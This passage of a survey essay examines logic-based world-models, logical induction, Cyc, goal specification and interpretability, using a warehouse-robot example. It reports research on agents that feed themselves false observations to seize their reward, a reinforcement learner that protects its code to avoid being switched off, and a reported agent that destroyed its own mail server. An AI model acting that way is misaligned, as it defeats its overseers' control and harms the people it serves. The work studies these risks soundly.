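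The engineer could add each exception to the precondition. The robot would then have to establish that there is no glue, no burnt-out motor and so on before it could conclude that it can pick anything up, and the list would still be incomplete. Alternatively, she could leave the exceptions out and write "if and only if", as Reiter's precondition axioms do. Soutchanski does this openly, ignoring all "minor" qualifications. This is harmless in a lecture about toy blocks, but in a warehouse it makes the world-model false, and the robot can then prove that a plan will work when it won't. Each step of the proof is valid, so an inspector who checks only the reasoning will miss the error.

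McCarthy and Hayes suggested a kind of rule that allows exceptions. The store would contain the sentence that dialling a friend's number normally leads to a conversation. If that outcome is consistent with everything else in the store, the program may conclude that the conversation will probably happen. A sentence reporting that the telephone system is out of order would block the conclusion, so the caller wouldn't have to rule out a breakdown in advance. They warned that these ideas were very tentative and might prove useless. One difficulty they noted is that no program can decide in every case whether a sentence is consistent with a given set of others.

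### Putting numbers on sentences

"Probably" is still too vague for an expected utility maximiser, which needs numerical probabilities. The warehouse robot rejected the short aisle because it gave a broken parcel a probability of one in ten, but the sentence "wheels may slip on a wet floor" contains no such number. A machine that acts only on proofs of success would refuse the short aisle however small the risk, and it would refuse the long aisle too if anything could go wrong there.

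The usual way to combine logic with probability is to assign weights to possible worlds. A possible world here is a complete list of which sentences are true and which are false, and the list must be logically consistent. The weights add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. Suppose that a robot in the wet aisle slips one time in five, that half of all slips break the parcel, and that nothing else breaks it. There are four combinations:

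| Slips? | Parcel breaks? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 0.8 |

The worlds in which the parcel breaks have a total weight of 0.1, which is the probability the decision rule uses. The table also gives the probability of any compound sentence, such as 0.2 for "The robot slips or the parcel breaks".

McCarthy and Hayes objected to attaching probabilities to every sentence for two reasons. First, they did not see how to do it for statements containing "all" or "some" in a way that matches how strongly people believe them. An engineer may treat "every parcel has a label" as a fact about her warehouse, but if each of 10,000 parcels independently has a 99.9% chance of having a label, the probability that all of them do is about one in 22,000. Second, they argued that people usually lack the information to assign numbers. A thousand yes-or-no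 fluents have 2^1000 combinations, a number with more than 300 digits, and nobody could supply a weight for each.

Bayes nets, the dependency diagrams that Yudkowsky preferred to pure logic, greatly reduce this burden. If each of the thousand fluents depends directly on at most three others, the engineer needs at most eight numbers per fluent, or 8,000 in total. She can estimate many of them from records of past deliveries. This resolves much of the complaint about missing information, but someone must first decide which fluents depend on which.

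Probability also eases the qualification problem. The engineer can set the chance that a pickup fails for some unlisted reason at 1%, so the robot no longer believes anything false about glue. That figure may be accurate as an average over many pickups, but it should rise sharply if the robot's camera shows a puddle of glue around parcel 7. It will stay at 1% unless some sentence in the world-model connects glue with stuck parcels.

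### Being unsure of a calculation

Putting weights on possible worlds creates a separate problem, called logical omniscience. Logically inconsistent worlds get no weight, so everything that follows from the robot's certain beliefs has a probability of 1. Ordinary probability theory therefore describes a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion from what it knows.

Suppose the robot knows the exact size of 200 parcels and of a van, and has to decide within a minute whether they will all fit. The answer follows from the measurements, so the correct probability is either 0 or 1, but finding out which could take hours. The robot would do better to estimate 0.7 from its experience of similar loads. Standard theory doesn't allow that estimate, because the robot has all the facts about the parcels and the van and is uncertain only about what logically follows from them.

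*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from MIRI, described an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises it over time. In the language of arithmetic, the sentences include unproved conjectures and statements about the results of long computations and about the algorithm's own probabilities.

The idea comes from a stock market in which each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm's probability for a sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited amount. This condition covers every strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast, meaning in polynomial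 time.

This condition forces the prices to become consistent with each other. Suppose "the parcels fit" and "the parcels don't fit" are both priced at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will pay out exactly $1, whichever is true. If such mistakes went on forever, the trader's profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making them. Likewise, if one sentence implies another, the price of the implied sentence can't stay below the price of the first forever.

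The prices also predict results before they are proved. If one kind of calculation always turns out the same way, a strategy based on that pattern can buy shares before anyone completes the next calculation. The market can prevent the strategy from profiting only by learning the pattern too. In a shorter account of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say that logical inductors "outpace their underlying deductive process". They also show that a logical inductor trusts its own reasoning and expects its future beliefs to be better than its present ones. In the limit, its predictions are at least as good, up to a constant factor, as those from the weighting of programs by length that AIXI uses.

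Some sentences are neither provable nor refutable, so a market that paid out only on proof would never settle their shares. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable (2024)* explains that the algorithm instead values a trader's shares in every world consistent with the theorems proved so far, where "consistent" refers only to the logic of "and", "or" and "not". An unprovable sentence can therefore have a price above zero, and the prices of a sentence and its negation can add up to $1.

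This also gives an idea of how much computation the algorithm needs. If a trader holds shares in 30 unrelated sentences, the algorithm may have to check 2^30 combinations of true and false, which is more than a billion. Each strategy also takes the current prices as an input, so the algorithm has to find prices that the strategies can't exploit even when their trades depend on those prices. It repeats this every day for a growing collection of strategies. Unlike AIXI, the algorithm is computable, but this means only that each day's work eventually ends. Its guarantees concern the long run and don't say when the prices will be good, so the robot with one minute to load a van can't use it. Logical induction does show that a reasoner without logical omniscience can meet a demanding standard of rationality, which was an open question before 2016.

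A logical inductor would also be less readable than it sounds. Each of its beliefs is a sentence with a probability attached, but to find out why a probability is 0.7, an inspector would have to examine the combined trades of a great many strategies, none of which anyone wrote to explain anything.

### Cyc

Cyc is the largest attempt to apply these ideas beyond toy examples. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984. He wanted to give a machine the common sense that encyclopedias leave out because their readers already have it, such as the fact that people can't be in two places at once. He and his staff spent decades entering this knowledge by hand. They planned for an inference engine, a program that derives new sentences from stored ones, to do the reasoning.

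Designers of such a system have to trade what its language can express against how fast it can reason. A knowledge graph, which stores simple links such as "parcel 7 is on shelf 3", is quick to search but poorly suited to a sentence like "the clerk believes that every parcel from Leeds has arrived". Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, report that Cyc overcame this trade-off and reasons in real time in higher-order logic, which can express statements about properties and other statements as well as objects. That would be a considerable technical achievement, although the report comes from Cyc's founder, Lenat.

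Cyc did not lead to general competence. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* describes its results as rather unimpressive for the huge resources that went into it, and adds that knowledge is of little use to a machine without a mechanism for applying it to real problems. The difficulties with relevance and unlisted preconditions grow with the store of knowledge, which weakens the possible defence that Cyc's store was still too small. Each new rule needs its own exceptions and makes it harder to find the few sentences that matter to a given question. Dreyfus and others had observed that symbolic AI succeeded in areas like chess, where the programmer knows in advance everything that could be relevant. Cyc's record fits that observation, though a better-organised project might have done more.

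Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argue that Cyc has an advantage over language models, which produce plausible text that may or may not be correct. Cyc gives the full chain of reasoning behind each answer, and a person can look up the source of the knowledge used in each step. They list 16 things a trustworthy AI should be able to do and claim that explicit knowledge with an inference engine could, in theory, provide many of them. They also argue that language models reason poorly, though later models have weakened that claim. Better reasoning doesn't affect the argument from auditing, because a model can reason well and still leave no reliable record of how it reached its answer.

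The best objection is that the audit covers the easy part. Valid steps prove a conclusion only if the premises are true and complete enough for the case, and knowing who entered a rule doesn't show whether it applies to a parcel stuck down with glue. Before Cyc can reason about a customer's email, something has to pick out what matters in the email and translate it into logic. If a language model does that, the most error-prone step happens inside an opaque representation. Lenat and Marcus could answer that the translation at least produces a definite sentence, which a person can compare with the email. This helps with short, high-stakes questions, such as whether two drugs are safe together. It helps less when the sentence is correct but the translation left out something important.

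Lenat and Marcus conclude that any trustworthy general AI will have to combine logic with language models, whose abilities they grant are "often uncanny".

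## Connecting the utility function to things in the world

An engineer who wants parcel 7 at the dock can give the warehouse robot that goal in one line, because the robot's world-model already has symbols for the parcel and the dock:

U(s) = 1 if At(Parcel7, Dock, s), and 0 otherwise

A neural network has no symbol called Parcel7. To give a network the same goal, she would first have to find out which of its numbers, if any, represent the parcel. Explicit representations therefore seem to make goals easy to state.

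The engineer wants a cardboard parcel at the dock, but the formula contains only symbols. The robot has to judge from its sensors whether the formula is true, and it may be able to interfere with those sensors. It may also learn a better world-model that has no symbol for the parcel.

### Scoring what the agent observes

The simplest kind of utility function scores the robot's observations directly. Suppose the robot gets a utility of 1 whenever its camera shows parcel 7 at the dock. Taping a photograph of that scene to the lens would then give the robot as much utility as delivering the parcel, with less work.

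Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using an imaginary device called the delusion box. In each cycle, the world produces an observation oᵉ, and the box applies a small program d to it, so the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). The agent chooses d as part of its action. At first, d leaves every observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which agents would use the box to feed themselves false observations.

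One of their agents is a reinforcement learner, which maximises the reward it receives as part of its input, as AIXI does. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 in every cycle is worth at least p per cycle. Leaving the box alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), even if a world without a box would always pay the maximum. Using the box is therefore certain to be the better choice once

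p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an honest average of 0.5 uses the box by the time p passes 0.67, and one that expects 0.9 uses it by the time p passes 0.91. An agent that explores until it is nearly certain that the box exists will therefore use it, however well it was doing before. According to the short reference entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

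An agent with a goal instead of a reward does no better if the goal concerns observations. Ring and Orseau halve the value of the goal for each cycle of delay. If reaching it honestly takes 20 cycles and faking the right observations takes 5, the agent uses the box once p exceeds 2^(5 − 20), or about one in 33,000. An agent that earns utility by predicting its inputs correctly sets the box to produce predictable inputs. Of the four agents they consider, only the one that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally and give proofs only where they could find them.

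A reinforcement learner that deceives itself may still be dangerous. Once it has fixed its reward at 1, the main thing that can reduce its total reward is a change to its program. Ring and Orseau also considered a setting in which the environment can overwrite the agent's code, and argued that, under reasonable conditions, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can fake the reward without altering its other observations, so it can still see someone coming to switch it off.

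### Scoring what the agent infers

The classic risk argument is usually about a different kind of agent. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* explicitly sets aside reinforcement learners, which may "wirehead" (seize control of their own reward), and assumes a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs. With such a function, the robot would score the parcel's location and use the camera only as evidence of it.

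The computer scientist Bill Hibbard worked out how an agent that learns its own world-model could do this. He explained the idea with his dogs. They were out of sight, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. His judgement relied on a model inferred from past observations, and he would avoid delusions because they would make that model worse. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turns this into two steps. The agent first picks the model that best explains its history h, which includes everything it has done and observed:

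λ(h) = argmax(q) P(h | q) × ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that model q would produce that history, and ρ(q) is the model's prior probability, which is higher for shorter models. With q as the chosen model, the agent then computes

u(h) = Σ(z) P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, such as the parcel's successive positions, and u_q gives the utility of each. The result is an average over everything that could be going on in the world, given what the agent knows.

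This makes the photograph useless. The agent's history includes taping a photograph to the lens, so the world-model predicts with near certainty that the parcel is still on shelf 3, whatever the camera shows. The formula has to include actions because camera images alone wouldn't distinguish the photograph from the parcel.

Hibbard tested the idea on two small worlds. In one, the agent can directly observe a variable that is either true or false and takes a new random value every four cycles. The agent's utility is 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable's current value. If it watches the variable, it is right in three of every four cycles and has an even chance in the other, which gives an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its own observations, it can only guess and the average falls to 0.5, so it leaves them alone.

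Hibbard acknowledged that two examples don't prove that every agent of this kind will behave well. In both examples, the agent needs to keep observing because the variable it has to match keeps changing at random. If the world were fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model wouldn't need further observations. Hibbard also proved that an agent won't replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy, because it judges the replacement by its present function. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict gain and that nothing outside the agent can read or alter its program.

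An agent with this design also acts on any errors in its model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines that he models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

A more basic difficulty is that the programmer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. For chess, which people understand completely, she can write both together. For the physical world, Hibbard proposed that she write descriptions for the agent to match against whatever model it learns. "John Smith is healthy" could come with a name, an address and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. The problem is now to find John Smith in a model that nobody wrote, rather than to protect the sensors. Hibbard assumed that algorithms for this matching exist but did not describe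 them.

### The diamond maximiser

Human goals make a poor test of this matching because nobody can define them exactly. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on a reference website to which Yudkowsky contributed, uses a goal that looks easy to define. An agent with unlimited computing power and no rivals is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The ontology identification problem is the difficulty of linking such a goal to the right things in the agent's world-model.

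AIXI can't be given the goal of maximising the number of diamonds, because its hypotheses are programs with no labelled parts. If it has a webcam, people can identify the images a program predicts, but not a count of diamonds inside the program. Arbital describes an extreme case where a program predicts the webcam images by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and makes the predictions. The number of diamonds might then appear only in the simulated civilisation's thoughts. If the programmers instead rewarded AIXI for webcam images of diamonds, it would put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

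The programmers could make the world-model explicit to solve this. Suppose they know the physics of 1900 and allow only hypotheses in which the world consists of atoms. Every hypothesis represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four type-6 objects. Anyone can read this function, and as far as the programmers know, every symbol in it has a clear meaning.

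Then the agent's experiments produce evidence for nuclei and quantum mechanics. It can't adopt the new physics, because it can only consider worlds made of classical, indivisible atoms. The simplest such world that fits the evidence contains a gigantic computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent now tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the imagined universe around that computer. Nobody knows what it would do as a result, but it has no reason to make diamonds in the real one.

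Allowing quantum hypotheses wouldn't be enough to repair the agent, because a quantum world would contain no type-6 objects and the utility function would give every outcome there the same score. An inspector who could read the world-model would notice the gigantic computer, which is an advantage over AIXI, but she would still need a new definition of diamond.

In this case she could supply one by defining a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and the electrons around it. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports no known general formula for it. The new definition also raises questions that didn't arise under the old one. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 but forms the same bonds, so she would have to decide whether a crystal of it counts as diamond. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We can know all about its brain and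 still have to decide how much we care about it. Rebinding can therefore involve a choice about what to value.

A change in how the agent represents the world could break the link to its utility function even without new physics. A realistic agent would represent an aeroplane by its wings when thinking about lift and by its atoms when thinking about corrosion. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything about quarks. The agent could ask its programmers what to do, but it would first have to find them in the new model, and it would face the same problem if its definition of a programmer mentioned carbon atoms.

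Arbital's main suggestion is to restrict the agent to a modelling language that people understand, such as networks of causes and effects, and let it learn the model. If the language is rich enough, the best model may contain diamond as one of its categories. A program could search the model for a category that fits a description, such as a thing made of certain parts and bonded to four others of its kind, or the usual cause of pictures of diamonds. It could repeat the search whenever the model changed. This is still an argument for explicit representations, but it requires only that the language be known in advance.

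One commenter on the Arbital page thinks the difficulty comes from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write its definition into a fixed ontology, which everyone agrees would be hopeless for a real goal. An agent that had learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same method to work out what the word means under new physics. This seems right about learned concepts, but it assumes that the agent's goal refers to the concept it has learned, and the page offers no method for ensuring that.

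### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) proposed a way to translate the utility function itself. An agent faces an ontological crisis, in his terms, when it replaces its ontology and its goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. Defining utility over observations would avoid the crisis, because the sensors stay the same when the model changes, but it would bring back the delusion box problem.

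Let U be a utility function on the states of the old ontology. De Blanc looks for a translation φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The new utility function, U∘φ, translates a new state into old terms and takes the average utility of the result. He also defines a translation φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, although it need not exactly undo φ.

A good pair of translations lets each model imitate the other. Write T₀ˣ for the old model's probabilities of moving from one state to another after action x, and A₀ for its probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the same for the new model. D(P ‖ Q) measures how badly the probabilities Q predict events that really follow P, and it is zero when the two agree. De Blanc's method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

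Σ(x) [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The first term compares the new model's prediction of an action's effect on a state with the prediction obtained by translating that state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The second term makes the same comparison with the models swapped. The last two terms compare the sensor readings. They follow de Blanc's verbal description because his printed formula has an extra translation in each of these terms that doesn't match the description.

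A machine with a single slot shows how this works. In its old model the slot holds either carbon, with a utility of 1, or silicon, with a utility of 0. The machine can insert either element, and a sensor reports which one is there. The machine then learns that carbon comes in two forms. In its new model, inserting carbon gives carbon-12 nine times out of ten and carbon-14 otherwise, and the sensor reports "carbon" for both. The best φ is:

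| Old state | From carbon-12 | From carbon-14 | From silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Silicon | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the other direction, φ⁻¹ turns carbon into carbon-12 with probability 0.9 and carbon-14 with probability 0.1, and leaves silicon unchanged. Each model then predicts the other perfectly, so every term in the sum is zero. The new utilities are 1 for carbon-12, 1 for carbon-14 and 0 for silicon.

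The machine gives carbon-14 full utility because its old model could not distinguish it from carbon-12. This answers Arbital's question about carbon-14, but without using any information about what the programmers wanted. If they cared only about carbon-12, the machine could not learn that from either model.

De Blanc tried the method on a corridor that an agent believes has four squares but actually has five. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. His program started from random translations and improved them step by step. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent kept its goal. It split the middle of the five squares almost equally between the old second and third squares. If the goal had been to stand on the old second square, the middle square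 would have had a utility of about 0.5. Whether that value is appropriate depends on why someone wanted the agent to stand there.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would improve on it. It works only for models with a finite list of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, so it can't handle even the addition of a camera. The method compares only the structure of the states and ignores the readable names that made the original goal easy to write.

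### Learning values from text

Instead of writing a utility function, designers can have the machine learn one, as networks learn to recognise cats. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares explored ways to build a system that learns what to value, including from labelled examples. He warned that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", and that its program could poorly match what people intended. MIRI announced the paper in *New report* (2015), years before language models could discuss ethics.

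Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that such models should make MIRI's staff more optimistic. He distinguished three things: a machine that understands human values internally, a function that people can consult to learn how good an outcome is, and a machine that pursues the outcomes this function favours. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to lack understanding of human values, but he thought it had expected both the function and the pursuit to be hard to obtain. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) supports his reading, since it lists specifying the right objective as one of two major technical obstacles.

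Barnett thought OpenAI's GPT-4 was close to providing the function. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answers. He argued that because human values are complex, engineers should let a machine learn the utility function instead of writing it by hand, but that this complexity is little evidence about how hard alignment is.

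A language model also copes well with the diamond maximiser's crisis. Its training text covers chemistry and nuclear physics, so it can explain that diamonds are still diamonds after the discovery of protons. People can ask it in English, so they don't have to find a type-6 object inside it. Its training text helps less when the physics is unknown or when nobody has discussed the moral question.

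Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He considers accurate prediction theoretically straightforward and shaping preferences hard, so in his view predicting moral judgements is the easier problem. Barnett answered that he had never attributed the opposite view to MIRI, and that his point was about the function people can consult. This part of the dispute is largely about what MIRI used to say. Barnett seems right that its writers presented specifying goals as a serious problem in its own right. Yudkowsky also seems right that solving it would not determine the machine's motives.

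The function's usefulness matters more. A critic of Barnett's argument remarked that a programmer could also write "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good", which would be a short but useless specification. Another commenter found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model inside the machine could follow the machine's reasoning and share its knowledge. The language model would therefore give much better advice, but the machine would still have to act on it.

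Suppose a planner does act on it by maximising the language model's rating. The model rates descriptions of outcomes, so the planner can raise the rating by improving either the outcome or just the description. This is the delusion box problem again, with text in place of camera images. Hibbard's remedy would be to take the description from an accurate world-model. Even then, a planner that compares millions of outcomes will tend to choose one that the language model overrates, and the model's sensible answers to everyday questions are weak evidence of how well it rates such outcomes.

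Several people in the discussion questioned whether GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences. One asked what evidence about a network's internal motives could justify that claim. Vojta Kovarik, who mostly sided with MIRI, accepted that current language models care about people's preferences and said the problem was making powerful systems care robustly. He wanted to see models resist, without extra filters, attempts to talk them out of their rules, and to see concern for people survive much stronger optimisation. A commenter on MIRI's side considered the success of deep learning bad news overall because deep learning is "incredibly opaque", but saw a small benefit in language models because English sentences that people could read might become an essential part of a machine's thinking.

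Later work partly supports Barnett on hand-written goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an organism's values come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations, and that no single utility function can replace them. That is a good reason not to write one by hand, but one could still be a useful approximation. Developers already train language models with reward models, which are networks that score each answer with a single number for how much people would like it. The paper also concludes that AI, lacking the self-maintaining drive of living things, does not value survival. But Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner also lacks that drive, and it still protects its code because doing so lets it keep receiving reward.

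Evidence about what models choose bears more directly on MIRI's reply than evidence about what they know. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) presents AI systems with dilemmas to find out which values they put first. One dilemma requires a choice between an action supported by compassionate care and access to healthcare, among other values, and one supported by values such as truth-telling and professional responsibility. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, to identify who acts on each value and whom it affects, which is the sort of use Barnett had in mind. But a choice in a written dilemma has no consequences for the system, and it may act differently when it has real tools.

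*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner, when it could have asked that person to change a password. This left its owner without email too. The paper compares the failure to the frame problem and attributes it to a lack of common sense about consequences. But the agent would have behaved the same way if it had foreseen the owner's loss and given it too little weight, and it had no written utility function that anyone could read to find out which had happened.

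## How much the labels in a symbolic model tell a reader

An engineer can correct the warehouse robot by editing a sentence in its store, which she can't do with a neural network. Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 MIRI post, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, describes the common view behind this contrast, partly to raise doubts about it. On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but engineers who can also inspect its workings have more ways to check it. Logic-based systems usually allow such inspection and neural networks usually don't, though networks are often more capable.

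### What inspection adds to testing

A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Transparency in safety-critical systems* illustrated the point with quicksort, a standard program for sorting lists. It makes tens of millions of comparisons for a typical list of a million items, but about 500 billion for the worst ones. The worst lists are so rare that someone who tests the program on 1,000 random lists will almost certainly miss them, but an attacker who reads the program can construct one and use it to bring the system down.

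People who can read a program can also prove things about it. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets its specification, a precise formal statement of what the system must or must not do. Such a proof covers every input, including rare ones. Muehlhauser noted that engineers had applied formal verification to flight controls, pacemakers and computer chips, and that one chip fault had cost Intel $500 million. Logical sentences suit this method because they have precise meanings within the logic.

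He also quoted the researcher John Fox's warning that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate hazards. The qualification problem therefore affects safety proofs as well as plans.

Muehlhauser quoted Bostrom and Yudkowsky on learned systems. They thought it might be nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, a complicated neural network had reached a judgement. They considered a learner based on decision trees or Bayes nets much more transparent, since an auditor might discover the reason for its judgement by inspecting it.

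Muehlhauser wasn't sure that such differences would persist in large systems. A logical AI with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayes net with 200 nodes, but that might not hold with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. He wrote that people can at least ask the Bayes net "what it believes about X", which they can't necessarily do with the rules. In a footnote he added that a Bayes net whose hundreds of nodes match no human concepts is not necessarily more transparent than a large neural network.

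One reader objected that asking a model about X assumes that some node means exactly X, that people know which node it is, and that they know how they know this. Another replied that a Bayes net can also answer questions that match no single node, such as how probable A is given B. But whoever asks this still has to know what A and B stand for.

### The sprinkler network with and without names

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth argued that the names on the nodes make symbolic models look more understandable than they are. His example is a small Bayes net in the style of Judea Pearl. The season affects whether the sprinkler is on and whether it rains. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, which can make it slippery.

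Wentworth gave no numbers, so suppose that on a summer day the sprinkler is on with probability 0.5 and it rains, independently, with probability 0.2. The pavement is wet if either happens and dry otherwise. A wet pavement is slippery with probability 0.8, and a dry one never is. The table shows this network worked through twice, first with its names and then with random strings in their place. The season is summer in both versions, written as kq7 = 1 in the second.

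| With names | With random strings | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The pavement is wet | hb9 = 1 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 |
| The pavement is slippery | tz1 = 1 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| It rained and the pavement is slippery | xm4 = 1 and tz1 = 1 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| It rained, given a slippery pavement | xm4 = 1, given tz1 = 1 | 0.16 / 0.48 = 0.33 |
| It rained, given a slippery pavement and the sprinkler on | xm4 = 1, given tz1 = 1 and vd2 = 1 | 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.2 |

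When the variables have names, the last two rows look like common sense. A slippery pavement is evidence of rain, but it stops being evidence once we learn that the sprinkler was on. If random strings replace the names, the calculation is identical, but nobody could tell whether it concerns the weather. Wentworth pointed out that the same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and how much he exercises, how these affect his sleep, and how his sleep affects his productivity the next day.

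Wentworth granted that causal models aren't meant to solve the problem of connecting labels to real objects, but he thought this connection is exactly what interpretability is about. Interpretability research tries to find out what the internal quantities of a trained model represent and compute. A typical success would be finding a unit in a neural network that reliably activates in response to trees. To check that a node named "tree" in a Bayes net really represents trees, a researcher would have to ignore the name and do the same work. Wentworth even suggested that we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, because its unnamed units make it obvious that we don't know what they represent.

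A commenter replied that the names are part of the model because the data come with them. If a weather station supplied the column called "rain", the name records where the numbers came from. This is a good reply for measured variables, but it doesn't cover variables that a learning program invents to explain the measurements. A neural network's inputs also have known meanings, such as the brightness of a particular pixel.

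### Wishful mnemonics

The computer scientist Drew McDermott had made a similar complaint about symbolic AI in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Mitchell (2021) recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that McDermott objected to researchers giving a program's main loop a name like "UNDERSTAND". He called such names wishful mnemonics. They beg the question and may mislead many people, including the researcher. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

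*Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Ireson-Paine's later summary of McDermott's paper of the same title, notes that McDermott spent three pages on the label "is a". Programs often use links with this label to pass information from a general category to its members. Suppose a program has one such link from Sam to "eagle" and another from "eagle" to "endangered species". If it follows both, it concludes that Sam is an endangered species. English speakers don't make this mistake because they know that "is a" means different things in the two cases, but the program has only the links.

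McDermott worried about names that exaggerate what a program can do, and Wentworth about names that may not match anything in the world, but the same test works for both. If the engineer replaces "Holding" with "G0034" throughout the warehouse robot's axioms, the robot still finds its plan to fetch parcel 7, and nothing in the proof connects G0034 to holding. That connection depends on things outside the proof, such as the software that updates the store when a pressure sensor in the gripper responds. If the gripper closes on a loose strap, the store will contain the sentence "Holding(Parcel7)" while the parcel is still on its shelf.

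People who can't name a network's units can still give the whole network, or a test of it, a wishful name, which weakens Wentworth's remark about luck. Mitchell gives the example of tests with names like "reading comprehension". These tests covered only a narrow part of the skill, and many of them let a machine succeed through statistical shortcuts. When machines scored higher than people on some of them, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

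Names can also mislead reviewers. A commenter on *Transparency in safety-critical systems* described code that correctly computes X and is named for it. Someone later extends the code to compute Y and Z as well, and on those it fails 0.01% of the time. Reviewers who trust the name don't write the tests that would expose the failure. The commenter proposed having two teams build the system separately and then test each other's version without seeing the source code. Another participant answered that misleading names are a problem for informal review but not for mechanical proof. Names don't affect a proof checker's result, but people still have to decide whether the theorem it checked is about the right things.

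### Symbols whose makers know what they mean

Engineers rarely find the symbols in a model unfamiliar, because they usually build the model and decide how each symbol gets its value. A commenter on Wentworth's post explained that the value of "season" might come from a calendar and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Each of these links is simple enough to check separately. A deep network might learn to ignore the valve sensor when other evidence contradicts it. This could make the network more robust to a broken sensor, but engineers would find it hard to discover when and why the network ignores the sensor.

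Wentworth answered that variables in large hand-written programs also drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. He agreed that, for systems of the same size, the problem is much worse when a computer generates the structure. His critic took this as an admission that deep learning is less interpretable after all. Wentworth replied that a fair comparison has to be between systems that solve the same problems. Nobody can hand-write a logical model that does what deep networks do, so a logical model that matched them would also have to generate its structure from data.

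The reply about makers therefore holds for models that people can build by hand. A general world-model is probably not one of them, since decades of writing common sense into Cyc by hand have not produced one.

A second example from the discussion shows that readable steps can expose a bad label. Suppose someone writes a "tree detector" that looks for green pixels. Wentworth called this detector uninterpretable, since anyone who takes it to represent trees will be wrong. That is true of its name, but a reader can still predict from the rule, before autumn, that it will miss trees without leaves, because "green pixel" has a clear meaning. To make the same prediction about a network that had learned this shortcut, someone would first have to discover that it relied on the colour green.

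### Following one decision and understanding the model

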